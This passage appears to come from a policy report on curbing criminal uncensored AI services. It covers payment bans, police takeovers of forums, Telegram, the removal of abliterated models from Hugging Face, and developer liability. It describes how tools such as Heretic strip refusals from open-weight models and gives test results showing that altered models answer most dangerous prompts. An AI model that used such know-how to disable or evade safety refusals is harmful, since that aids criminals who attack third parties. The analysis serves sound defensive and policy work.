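The clearest test involving AI concerns a lawful company, Civitai, whose website lets people share AI models and generate images, paying with a site currency called Buzz. Users had made sexual images of real people there without their consent. Under pressure from payment firms, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, made material depicting real people harder to find, and stopped users from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

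Civitai's card processor left despite the site's new rules. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, Civitai told users that the rules had "opened some doors" but had not satisfied the processor. Card payments stopped on May 22, a day earlier than announced. Civitai offered annual memberships in advance, promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within about a week, and said it had enough money to last for months. It refused to reverse the new rules because other card processors would not negotiate without them.

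Civitai then banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing payment firms and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. By October it had turned Civitai Green into a separate site that takes cards and is for non-sexual content, while promising to keep the main site "freedom-first". Losing card payments made the company change its rules and split its business, but did not close it.

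Users saved many of the banned models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face, which had not faced the same pressure. Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, also restricted sexual and celebrity models because of payment firms, leaving fewer easy places to host them. But an updated version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes searches in May 2026 for coded terms associated with abusive images, and the results suggest that Civitai still hosted many models suited to making such images.

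MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual videos, closed in May 2025 and blamed the loss of a "critical service provider", which it did not name. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the number of posts of such material on three other forums with the number expected from trends in other pornography there. Posts and requests rose. The closure can't explain all of the increase, because the rise on one forum began before the site closed and Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a week before the closure. There was no sign of an overall decline.

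Civitai gave in to payment pressure because it wanted to remain a legitimate business that accepts cards. The seller of Luciferus has no such ambition, so a payment firm has little leverage over them. Pressure on payments may do more to make lawful companies stop hosting material that criminals use than to shut down the criminals' own services.

### The censorship objection

Civitai's account also gives reasons against cutting off payments. The company said payment firms treat AI sites that allow adult material as high-risk even when the material is legal and moderated. No court ruled on the content, and users had nobody to appeal to. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls payment processors the "ultimate arbiter" of what is easily available online. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a book chapter on payment and advertising bans, notes that a site can struggle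 to replace Visa, Mastercard or PayPal because so few companies control the market.

Security work is vulnerable to the same treatment. A payment firm that bans "uncensored AI" could put a company such as Abliteration AI out of business without anyone showing that a customer had committed a crime. Political pressure can encourage such bans. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that in 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to cut off sellers of deepfake sexual images, and to look for those sellers as well as act on complaints. A firm that must search millions of merchants for them will be tempted to drop any that look similar.

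Payment firms can answer that they bear the cost when a seller cheats customers, and that nobody should have to process payments for a crime. These are good reasons to let them close the account of a service like Kriminal, which advertises identity fraud and exploit writing, but much weaker reasons to let them ban a whole category of lawful products.

Broad bans can also miss the criminals they are meant to stop. EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that card firms refused to serve regulated online pharmacies that require prescriptions, while rogue pharmacies got through by lying about what they sold. A narrower rule would protect lawful sellers better and probably catch more criminals. The payment firm would act on evidence about a particular merchant, such as a test purchase and the merchant's advertising. It would tell the merchant the reason and have someone other than the original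 decision-maker hear any appeal. The firm could freeze the account before the appeal, so a real criminal would gain little by appealing.

### Small subscriptions and large ransoms

Small subscription payments are easier to discourage than ransoms but harder to seize. A company whose files are locked may lose millions of dollars a day, so if it decides to pay, it will hire a specialist to buy Bitcoin. Someone considering a $13 subscription to Kriminal may give up on learning that he has to pay in cryptocurrency. If he does subscribe, he has to decide every month whether to pay again, and he may stop.

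Police have more to gain from seizing a ransom than a subscription payment for a criminally hosted AI model. Coveware's latest median ransom is $150,000, about 2,700 times a $55 monthly subscription. An investigator can spend weeks tracing one ransom and hope to recover a worthwhile sum, but few police forces would do that for one subscription. Subscription payments are easier to find if the operator collects them at one address. Even so, the original WormGPT's two known addresses received only about a fifth of one median ransom in total.

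The seller's costs determine how much lost revenue he can bear. If the hypothetical service took cards and then lost half its income, as vDOS did, its revenue would fall from $16,500 a month to $8,250. That is less than the $11,700 it would cost to rent an eight-processor server for GLM-5.3, so the operator would have to raise prices or switch to a smaller model. A seller who runs a small model at home could keep operating with a fraction of the customers. One who has only ever taken cryptocurrency would have no card customers to lose.

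## Infiltrating forums and marketplaces

Even a seller who accepts no card payments has to find customers and persuade them to pay a stranger. Criminal forums help with both. Police have infiltrated and seized forums and dark-web markets for more than a decade, and have secretly run a few themselves.

### What a forum gives a seller

An advertisement on a forum such as Exploit, where Luciferus appeared, reaches people who are already looking for criminal tools. Forums also help strangers trust one another. Intel 471's *After disruption, XSS cybercrime forum faces loss of trust* (2025) names escrow and user ratings as reasons criminals stay on forums even though many now trade on Telegram. In escrow, the buyer pays a middleman, often a forum administrator, who holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery. Ratings let a seller build a reputation under a nickname. Either the buyer or the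 seller can ask a moderator to settle a dispute.

Europol, the EU's police agency, said the alleged administrator of XSS, a leading Russian-language forum, had made more than €7 million as a middleman (Paganini, 2026, *XSS.is, The Forum That Ran the Ransomware Supply Chain Is Down*). Escrow suits expensive purchases such as private installations, while sellers of cheap subscriptions mainly need a forum for its audience and reviews.

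Disputes also leave evidence. Sophos' *Laughter in the dark* describes cheated criminals posting chat logs, cryptocurrency addresses, IP addresses and screenshots of their own desktops to prove their case. An investigator with an ordinary account can often read all of it.

### Test purchases and informants

Police made undercover purchases on Silk Road, the first big dark-web drug market, before they closed it in 2013. A criminal AI service is cheaper to test, since the most expensive one in the Malla study cost $150. A purchase rarely identifies the seller, but it gives police a payment address, a sample of the model's output and the seller's own description of what the model is for, which helps prove intent.

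*Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) notes that police on Silk Road used accounts taken over from cooperating members. One American agent was using a moderator's account to chat with the site's founder, Ross Ulbricht, when the FBI arrested Ulbricht. Investigators can abuse this access. Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent who investigated Silk Road, went to prison for using a cooperating employee's access to steal bitcoin from the site.

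Private companies recruit informants too. The FBI seized RAMP, a forum popular with ransomware groups, in January 2026. The security company PRODAFT then said it had the forum's database and invited former members to become informants, according to Hoffmann (2026). Members whose private messages are in the database have a strong reason to accept. A chatbot seller who works alone has no staff to recruit, so police might have more success recruiting the forum moderator who settled his disputes.

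### How Dutch police ran Hansa

In 2017 AlphaBay was the largest dark-web market, with more than 40,000 vendors and 200,000 buyers, according to the US attorney general. Hansa was a much smaller competitor. After a tip about its server's location and a year-long investigation, German police arrested Hansa's administrators, and Dutch police secretly took over the site.

The FBI and its partners closed AlphaBay in early July without saying they were responsible. Many users moved to Hansa, which the Dutch police were already running. The police had turned off encryption for private messages, so they could read buyers' street addresses. They ran the market for 27 days before closing it on July 20 and announcing the operation.

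Van Wegberg and Verburgh studied what happened next on Dream Market, which became the new market leader. From July, more than 60 people a day joined its forum, up from about 20. The researchers used usernames and PGP keys (codes vendors use to encrypt messages and prove their identity) to search for earlier accounts belonging to the 220 vendors who joined in July and August.

| Where the vendor had sold before | Share of the 220 |
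|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
| No traceable history | 40% |

After the Hansa announcement, vendors almost stopped arriving from Hansa, while the number of vendors with no history grew. The researchers suspect that many of these were experienced vendors who had abandoned their old names, and so lost their reputations and regular customers. A handful of vendors tried this but gave themselves away, for example by registering a new key with an old email address.

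The evidence is promising but limited. Hansa was so much smaller than AlphaBay that few of its vendors would have turned up on Dream Market anyway. The researchers did not know what share of new vendors lack a history in a normal month, so some of the 40% without one may have been real beginners. Two-thirds of the 131 vendors they could trace had taken no visible precautions.

Researchers who traced payments on dark-web markets found that when a market closed, about two-thirds of the users who moved chose the same new one, usually the largest. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* finds that vendors' earlier moves between markets also predict where they will go after a police operation. Police could therefore repeat the Hansa operation by taking over the likely successor before closing the leading market. This would work less well on AI services because some of their customers wouldn't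 need another seller.

The online drug trade has kept recovering from police closures. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that police closed Archetyp, a market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had about 64,000 by the end of November. But Europol also found that markets now close sooner and users trust them less.

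### Seized forums and their successors

Hacking forums have also come back after police action, though not always in good condition.

| Forum | Police action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| RaidForums | Founder's arrest and seizure, 2022 | BreachForums opened within weeks |
| BreachForums | Founder's arrest, 2023; seizure, 2024; arrests in France, 2025 | Several relaunches, one of them active in 2026 |
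| Cracked and Nulled | Seizure of both, January 2025 | Cracked returned at a new address within months |
| XSS | Arrest of alleged administrator and seizure, July 2025 | Back in a day, but divided and distrusted |
| RAMP | Seizure, January 2026 | Administrator said he would not rebuild it |

Cracked and Nulled probably mattered most to AI sellers. Together they had about 10 million users, many of them beginners, and Europol said both offered AI tools for finding security flaws. Police seized 17 servers and shut down Sellix, a payment processor that Cracked used. US prosecutors charged Lucas Sohn, an alleged administrator of Nulled. They say his work included handling escrow, and a middleman who holds the money for a deal will struggle to claim he knew nothing about it.

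Conor Fitzpatrick, the founder of BreachForums, was first sentenced to the 17 days he had already served. An appeals court overturned that sentence, and in September 2025 a judge gave him three years. The forum continued after both sentencings, although its users have faced trouble from other criminals as well as from police. In December 2026, a rival forum published data from a recent version of BreachForums, including private messages and 711,000 email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach*. Paganini (2026), in *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August*, reports that someone copied the data on August 11, as a new administrator was taking over.

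The XSS case shows why the speed of a forum's return is a poor measure of its recovery. Hackread's *Cybercrime Forum XSS Returns on Mirror and Dark Web* (2025) reported that it was back online one day after the seizure. But the relaunched forum had dismissed every moderator, wiped members' balances and asked returning users for a new deposit. Some members left for a forum called DamageLib, where KELA's *XSS Forum After Takedown* (2025) reported limited activity. More than a year after the arrest, DeepStrike (2026) still described XSS as fractured.

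Members also had reason to fear what police had learned. Whittaker (2025) reports in *European authorities arrest alleged admin of notorious Russian crime forum XSS* that French investigators had obtained a court order to monitor a chat server the administrator used. A member of Exploit claimed that police had two years of the server's logs.

Some of the displaced trade went to RAMP, which the FBI seized six months later. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) found ransomware groups afterwards on two other forums, Rehub and T1erOne. Rehub lets anyone register, while T1erOne requires either a record on other forums or a $450 fee. That is more than a year of Luciferus costs at $35 a month, so few beginners would pay it just to find a chatbot. If police pressure pushes forums to charge for entry, AI sellers could suffer more than ransomware groups, which want only a few skilled partners.

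Investigators also lose a place to watch when a forum closes. Intel 471 recorded 4,878 offers of access to hacked companies and other stolen logins in the year to May 2025, according to Paganini. It matched only 70 of them (1.4%) to companies that ransomware groups later named. The groups typically named these companies about 19 days after the offer appeared, which is long enough to warn a company.

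### Fake services

In March 2023 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) revealed that it had been running fake DDoS-for-hire sites, which several thousand people had visited. People who registered received no attack tools, and the NCA kept their details. Police warned users in Britain and sent information about foreign users to other countries. The NCA did not say how many sites it ran, so customers could not be sure that any other DDoS-for-hire site was real.

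Nobody has separated the effect of the fake sites from the effect of the accompanying seizures. Vu and colleagues collected 1,704 forum posts by 714 people about the wider campaign. These posts can show a change in mood, but not which measure caused it.

Police could easily build a fake WormGPT, since sellers already copy the name freely and the police would need only a convincing website and a sign-up page. But a customer who paid and got nothing would assume an ordinary swindler had cheated him, so police would have to reveal the trick, as the NCA did, to frighten anyone.

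The FBI secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service for criminals, until June 2021. The phones worked, so users spoke freely, and the FBI read about 27 million messages. Police around the world made more than 800 arrests. A working chatbot run by police might also collect useful evidence, but it would have to write malware and phishing emails for its customers.

### Reading customers' requests

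Police who took over a real service could see more than they did at Hansa. Customers of a drug market can encrypt messages so that only the vendor can read them, but a model has to receive a request in readable form to answer it. Whoever controls the server can therefore normally read everything. Payment records show only that a customer bought a subscription, while the requests may reveal the customer's plans and include documents the customer has already stolen. Police could record requests from the day they took over, even if the operator had never kept logs.

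Police might not need to take over a wrapper, because the AI company behind it already receives every request. They could ask the company to leave the account open for a few weeks while they identify the wrapper's customers. The company would then be knowingly serving criminals, so it would want a court order and a firm end date.

The FBI kept its access to Hive secret for six months. Secrecy would be even more useful against an AI service, because customers who learned of the operation could switch to running a model at home, where nobody else sees their requests, whereas Hansa's vendors still needed another market. The most careful criminals would probably leave first. Police should therefore wait longer to announce a takeover than the Dutch did, though a trial would eventually reveal it.

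### Whether distrust is cheap

Police can also attack sellers' reputations. ExLegi, a research institute that studies criminal markets, describes slander attacks, in which police leave fake reviews, and Sybil attacks, in which they pose as buyers and then fail to pay. It also describes online experiments on such methods with 392 participants. *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* (Sebagh, Lusthaus et al., 2022) presents attacks on reputation as an alternative to the usual arrests and takedowns.

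Fake reviews cost almost nothing to post, but they may have almost no effect in this trade because buyers already have good reason to expect fraud. Sophos found one swindler running at least 20 fake criminal marketplaces that each charged a $100 deposit. Subscribers can also test a chatbot themselves instead of relying on reviews.

Users of a criminal forum or marketplace can't tell whether police are running it. RAMP's users suspected their forum was a police trap, and Rapid7 thinks this suspicion helped scatter them, though there is no public evidence that police ran the forum. Police could honestly create similar doubt about criminal AI services by running one and later saying so.

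Distrust can have unwanted effects. In a web-based experiment, Gallo, Heath and colleagues, in *How to Disrupt a Market*, found that partly disrupting deliveries reduced sellers' sales and earnings but left the market more concentrated. A campaign against small AI sellers could similarly send their customers to the one seller everybody trusts. Criminals also try to repair trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* describes DarkNet Trust, a site set up to verify vendors.

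### Entrapment and police-made malware

Undercover police may generally give someone a chance to commit a crime, but they may not talk him into it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who ordered child abuse material after government agents had spent more than two years encouraging him by mail. Prosecutors had not proved that he was ready to commit the crime before the agents approached him. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords held that British police may offer the kind of opportunity that others might offer, but that a court can stop the prosecution if they incite the crime.

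Police could buy a subscription from the seller of Luciferus with little risk of an entrapment claim, since he offers it to everyone. A police chatbot that suggested targets to a hesitant beginner would be much harder to defend. The NCA largely avoided this problem by warning visitors to its decoy sites instead of prosecuting them.

Entrapment rules protect the suspect, but a criminal service run by police can also harm other people. In 2015 the FBI ran Playpen, a child abuse site, for about two weeks to identify its users, who continued to share images. When Dutch police ran the Hansa marketplace, they allowed drug sales but banned fentanyl because it was so dangerous. Police running a chatbot could supply code that doesn't work, and customers might not be suspicious, since the exploits in the Malla study didn't work either. A phishing email is harder to sabotage without the customer noticing,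 so if police couldn't identify and warn the target, they would have to refuse the request or invent a technical fault.

### Foreign evidence and lawful users

Evidence from a takeover often has to cross borders. In the Playpen case, a magistrate in Virginia approved a warrant that the FBI used to search computers far outside her district. Several courts found the warrant invalid, although most still admitted the evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that prosecutors could use ANOM messages, even though the FBI had obtained them through a European country it would not name. Other courts may exclude such evidence, so police should agree on the legal basis with their partners before they start recording.

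Europol warns that by the time investigators ask for data, the provider has often deleted it. Since August 2026, EU rules have let prosecutors in most member states order a service provider in another member state to hand over data, normally within ten days. These orders help with ordinary companies but not with a bulletproof host that ignores them.

A takeover also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Vu and colleagues note that most members of hacking forums are not provably involved in crime, and researchers and journalists have accounts too. The leaked BreachForums data included addresses of people who had never joined but appeared in other users' posts or messages, some of them presumably victims of data theft.

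The privacy problem is worse for AI services, because a security tester may paste a client's private code into an uncensored model. Secretly taking over a company such as Abliteration AI would expose many such secrets to police. The case for taking over Luciferus is much stronger, but a court could still require police to delete requests unrelated to a crime.

### Telegram

Many sellers use a forum to find customers and Telegram to serve them. *Where is Dmitry going?* (Allodi, Ricaldi and colleagues, 2024) argues that signs of trust help explain why criminals choose one platform over another. Telegram has no built-in equivalent of a forum's escrow or arbitration, so a good record on a forum gives a seller an advantage on Telegram. A Telegram bot is convenient for the seller because customers can use the chatbot in an app they already have.

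For years, Telegram rarely helped police. Its policy allowed it to disclose a user's details only in terrorism cases. In August 2024 French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, and prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes on the platform, which he denies. The next month Telegram said it would give authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request.

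The change had a quick effect. Telegram reported fulfilling 14 American requests, affecting 108 users, in the first nine months of 2024. By the end of the year, the total had risen to 900 requests, affecting 2,253 users. Part of the increase may have come from police sending requests they had previously thought pointless.

Telegram could in principle provide much more about a chatbot's customers. Bots can't use Telegram's end-to-end encrypted "secret chats", so the company's servers handle each request in a form it could read. In its policy, Telegram promises police only IP addresses and phone numbers, and a careful seller can hide both with a VPN and an anonymous number bought with cryptocurrency. Telegram can also delete the bot, but the seller can create another in minutes and post the new link on a forum. An investigator who has bought a subscription would see that link and could send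 Telegram a new request each time the seller moved, in the hope that the seller had once connected without the VPN.

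## Removing modified models from public repositories

Anyone can download an uncensored model for free instead of paying a seller on Telegram. Hugging Face alone hosts about three million models of all kinds, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). The company can delete any of them from its site, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. It also has to decide which of the models that answer harmful requests are meant for crime.

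### How a modified model spreads

A developer such as Alibaba or Mistral AI publishes a model's weights on Hugging Face. Someone else downloads them, modifies them so the model no longer refuses requests, and uploads the result under a new name. Other users compress that version to fit on a home computer, or merge its weights with another model's, and upload their own versions. Each upload gets its own page, with a description that may name the original model and the data used to train the new one.

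Abliterating a model, which means removing its tendency to refuse requests, used to take expertise. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that a free program called Heretic can now do it after two typed instructions, sometimes within minutes. The security company Alice used Heretic on six models and gave each 110 dangerous prompts. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the altered versions answered 96% to 100% of the prompts, while one of the originals had refused them all.

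### Finding uncensored models by their relatives

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find the uncensored models on Hugging Face and trace who used them. By June 2024 the site had more than 700,000 language models. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so testing them all on one machine would have taken more than 13 years.

The researchers inferred what a model would do from the models and datasets it came from. For example, the page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention safeguards, but it names a training dataset known to contain harmful material. The model is therefore probably uncensored. The researchers automated this reasoning in four steps:

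1. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for 41 well-known model names. They also collected 1,309 related datasets.
2. They built a graph with a link from each model or dataset to anything that someone had made from it.
3. They labelled 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 censored ones and 171 datasets, using the descriptions on their pages.
4. They trained a neural network on these examples to label everything else.

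The network turns each page's description into a list of numbers, *h*, and then combines the lists of neighbouring models and datasets in the graph:

new list for model *v* = sum over neighbours *u* of α(*v*,*u*) × *W* × *h*(*u*)

*W* is a table of numbers learned in training, and α(*v*,*u*) sets how much neighbour *u* counts. A final step converts the new list into a probability that the model is uncensored.

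The network flagged 11,598 models. In tests on the labelled examples, about 99% of the models it classified as uncensored had that label, compared with 83% for a simple keyword search. The researchers ran 84 of the flagged models on 55 harmful prompts and counted all 84 as uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, while 22 censored models answered 23%.

The check supports the method but doesn't give a reliable error rate for the whole list. The researchers drew 12 models at random from each of four groups, for a total of 48. The other 36 appear to be models that those 48 were derived from.

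### What the 11,598 models are

The flagged models are about two-thirds of the 17,104 examined, but the sample came from a search for uncensored models, so this share is not an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole. The table shows how people made the flagged models, and how often the 12 models tested in each group answered harmful prompts compared with the models they came from.

| Method | Models flagged | Answered by the source models | Answered by the new models |
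|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 8,647 | 72% | 68% |
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 21% | 78% |
| Merging | 744 | 62% | 66% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 13% | 68% |

Compression only makes smaller copies of models that already lack refusals, and one model may have several such copies. Without these copies, the count falls to about 2,950.

The list also includes ordinary base models, which developers train to predict text and others then build into chatbots and other products. The most downloaded model on it is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads. Mistral AI published it without safeguards, so the network correctly flagged it under the study's definition, but nobody had removed safeguards from it. Seven general-purpose models from Mistral AI and EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads on the list. WormGPT reportedly used one of the seven, GPT-J-6B, so ordinary models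 can end up in criminal services, but their download totals don't measure criminal supply.

The advertised purposes of modified models suggest that hacking is a small part of their use. The researchers found 413 models whose pages mentioned offensive cybersecurity, compared with 3,446 that mentioned sexual role-play.

The researchers also looked for websites built on the flagged models and confirmed 52. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the ten, WhiteRabbitNeo, presents itself as an assistant for security professionals. On three criminal forums, 32 listings referred to flagged models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free alternative to services like WormGPT.

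### More models and one removal

NPR counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic". These counts probably include many compressed copies, which Lin and colleagues counted separately, so the number of distinct models is likely much lower.

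Hugging Face's rules restrict models based on their purpose. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. This test resembles the one in the Budapest Convention and is just as hard to apply to general-purpose models.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker found the same uploader offering another abliterated GLM-5.3 and claiming it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version was still described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer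 questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

A rule about purpose is easy to evade if moderators judge purpose by the model's title. An uploader can delete the words "offensive cyber" without changing how the model works. Moderators would learn more by testing the model and asking whether the uploader had trained it on malware or phishing templates.

Hugging Face would need many more moderators to remove modified models. In 2025 Lin and colleagues found that it relied on user reports, and that only 16.5% of the models they flagged carried its "not for all audiences" warning. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by AI Forensics, a European watchdog, in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would digitally undress a woman in response to a plain request. The findings prompted regulatory scrutiny in the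 EU and Britain, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

### The dispute over lawful uses

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, compares AI models to search engines and says criminals use them because they are tools. He told NPR that a few companies now decide which questions are acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. His argument is about who controls information, so it would still apply even if removing modified models reduced crime.

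Defenders make a more practical case. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that the company's staff first tried and failed to analyse the attack with commercial models. Investigating a break-in means submitting large amounts of real attack material. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, complained that defenders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine this material or accounts that get flagged during an incident.

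Delangue's business depends on open models, but the problem he describes is real. It supports open-weight models in general more than abliterated ones, since a defender can often use an ordinary open-weight model. If that model also refuses, the defender needs an altered version and may not have time to make one during an attack. NPR also reports that security researchers use altered models to catch criminals, and that police may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

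Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that this is different from distributing the finished product to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

Woodward's distinction allows for measures short of deletion. Hugging Face could keep an altered model out of its search results, or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. Security researchers could still get the model, and investigators would have a record of who downloaded it if someone later used it in an attack. Some researchers would object to the record, and a criminal could give a false name, but a single honest user reposting the files would weaken the restriction more.

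### Legal notices

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let anyone report illegal content. A company that knows about such content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. But a notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Reporting only that a model never refuses requests doesn't meet that standard, because having or sharing such a model isn't generally a crime. A notice would be much stronger if it included the uploader's forum advertisement offering the model for break-ins.

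The Act also requires Hugging Face to tell an uploader why it removed a model. This would help a security researcher challenge a mistaken removal, and would make it harder for the company to remove one model and leave a near-identical one up without explanation.

American law puts less pressure on repositories to remove models. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil suits over material their users post, though not from federal criminal charges or copyright claims. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove reported sexual images within 48 hours, but not the models that can make them.

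### Licences and copyright

Copyright gives an American repository a stronger reason to act. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a host from damages if it promptly removes infringing material after a valid notice. Hugging Face's rules also ban infringing content, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

Police can't send a copyright takedown notice, because it has to come from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. The owner may also have no grounds to complain. Two popular licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone change, share and sell a model. They require people who pass on copies to keep certain notices, but an uploader who left them out can add them in a few minutes.

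Other licences forbid commercial or harmful uses. Lin and colleagues identified 98 open-weight uncensored models behind the 52 websites. The licences of 25 of these models barred commercial use, and 25 of the websites broke those licences. In these cases the website operator is at fault, and the uploader may have followed the licence. The copyright owner would do better to complain to the website's hosting company than to Hugging Face.

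Licence information also gets lost as copies spread. *LibreAGI* (2026), a study of the members-only archive of that name, found four compressed versions of a Qwen model listed under Apache 2.0, although their original pages said the base model's licence applied. Someone who trusted the archive's label could break the real licence without knowing it.

It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, because copyright normally requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights during training. An uploader who disputes an American takedown notice can have the files restored after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. To do so, the uploader has to give a name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction, which would deter most criminals but also some lawful researchers who publish anonymously.

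### Copies and mirrors

Nobody appears to have published download figures from before and after a repository removed a language model. The closest evidence comes from Civitai's ban on models of real people. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them, and 404 Media found about 5,000 re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Roughly nine in ten were not found there, though users may have saved the most popular ones or posted others elsewhere. The figures also don't show how many people downloaded the models.

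Uncensored language models are often copied to other sites before anyone asks for their removal. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they had flagged, or 33%, on at least one of five other platforms. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope had 1,670. The researchers searched by author and model name, so they would have missed renamed copies. They reported their findings to all the platforms, and two of them, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

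Models are harder to remove from BitTorrent than from hosting platforms, which can delete files, because BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another without a central server. Pirate Face, a website that turns Hugging Face models into BitTorrent downloads, lists more than 669,000 as eligible and says nobody can ever take its links down. But a link is useless if nobody is sharing the file. In September 2026, most of the trending models on its homepage had between one and nine people sharing them, and a 765 GB DeepSeek model had one. If Hugging Face deleted that model and the remaining person could upload at 20 megabits per second, a single download would take about three and a half days.

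LibreAGI tries to prevent such gaps by giving members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy is available. Its members are preparing for removals that mostly haven't happened. At the end of November, LibreAGI had just 33 items, 23 of them abliterated, and all the original pages were still on Hugging Face. Weidmann told NPR that he is also working to keep Heretic available in case platforms take down abliterated models.

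Even if every modified copy disappeared, people could make new ones from the original weights. With Heretic, this takes a few minutes for a small model. Altering GLM-5.3 costs between about $1,200 and $4,400, which is 10% to 38% of a month's rent for the eight-processor server that could run it. Anyone who can afford the server can probably afford the alteration, but they would need to find someone with the skill to do it. The alteration may also be unnecessary, because Fasano and colleagues often got past the unaltered model's safeguards with simple techniques.

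Removal therefore works worst against abliterated models. It is more likely to work against a model fine-tuned on a private collection of malware or phishing messages, because nobody else can remake the model without that collection. If Hugging Face removes the model within hours, it could do so before anyone has made a public copy, because Pirate Face accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face.

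Hugging Face could use its download counts to measure how much removals achieve. It could publish weekly figures for a removed model and for the closest alternatives still on its site. If downloads of the alternatives rose by as much as the removed model had been getting, the removal would have done little more than shift users to those alternatives.

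## Liability and release rules for model developers

Hugging Face can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so some lawyers and legislators want to target the company that publishes the original weights. Courts could make that company compensate the victims of crimes committed with altered copies. Governments could require it to test a model before release, or forbid the release. No court appears to have ruled yet on a claim over an altered open-weight model.

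### A negligence claim, element by element

Suppose a criminal modifies an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, uses it to write ransomware and locks a hospital's files. If the hospital sues the model's developer for negligence in an American court, it has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

American courts usually recognise a duty when someone's own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they hesitate to hold anyone responsible for a stranger's crime. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker had sold a woman's work address to a man who then killed her. New Hampshire's supreme court nevertheless held that the broker owed her reasonable care, because stalking was a foreseeable result of such a sale. That broker had one customer asking about one woman, whereas a developer who publishes weights doesn't know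 who will download them or whom those people will attack.

To show a breach, the hospital has to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken. Many courts weigh precautions with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only lowers the risk, P is the amount by which it does so. Suppose extra testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million attack from 3% to 2%. It prevents $5 million of expected loss, so the developer should do it. If criminals can undo the resulting safeguard so easily that the chance falls only to 2.9%, it prevents $500,000, and the developer can reasonably skip it.

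To prove causation, a hospital suing a model's developer over a cyberattack first has to show that the attack would not have happened without that model. This is hard because the criminal might have used another model, and investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a piece of malware. The court then asks whether the criminal's own acts broke the chain of causation between the model's release and the harm.

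In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against companies whose fertiliser products had allegedly been used in the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, argued that the companies could have sold a version that was harder to detonate. The court held that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen how the bombers would use the products.

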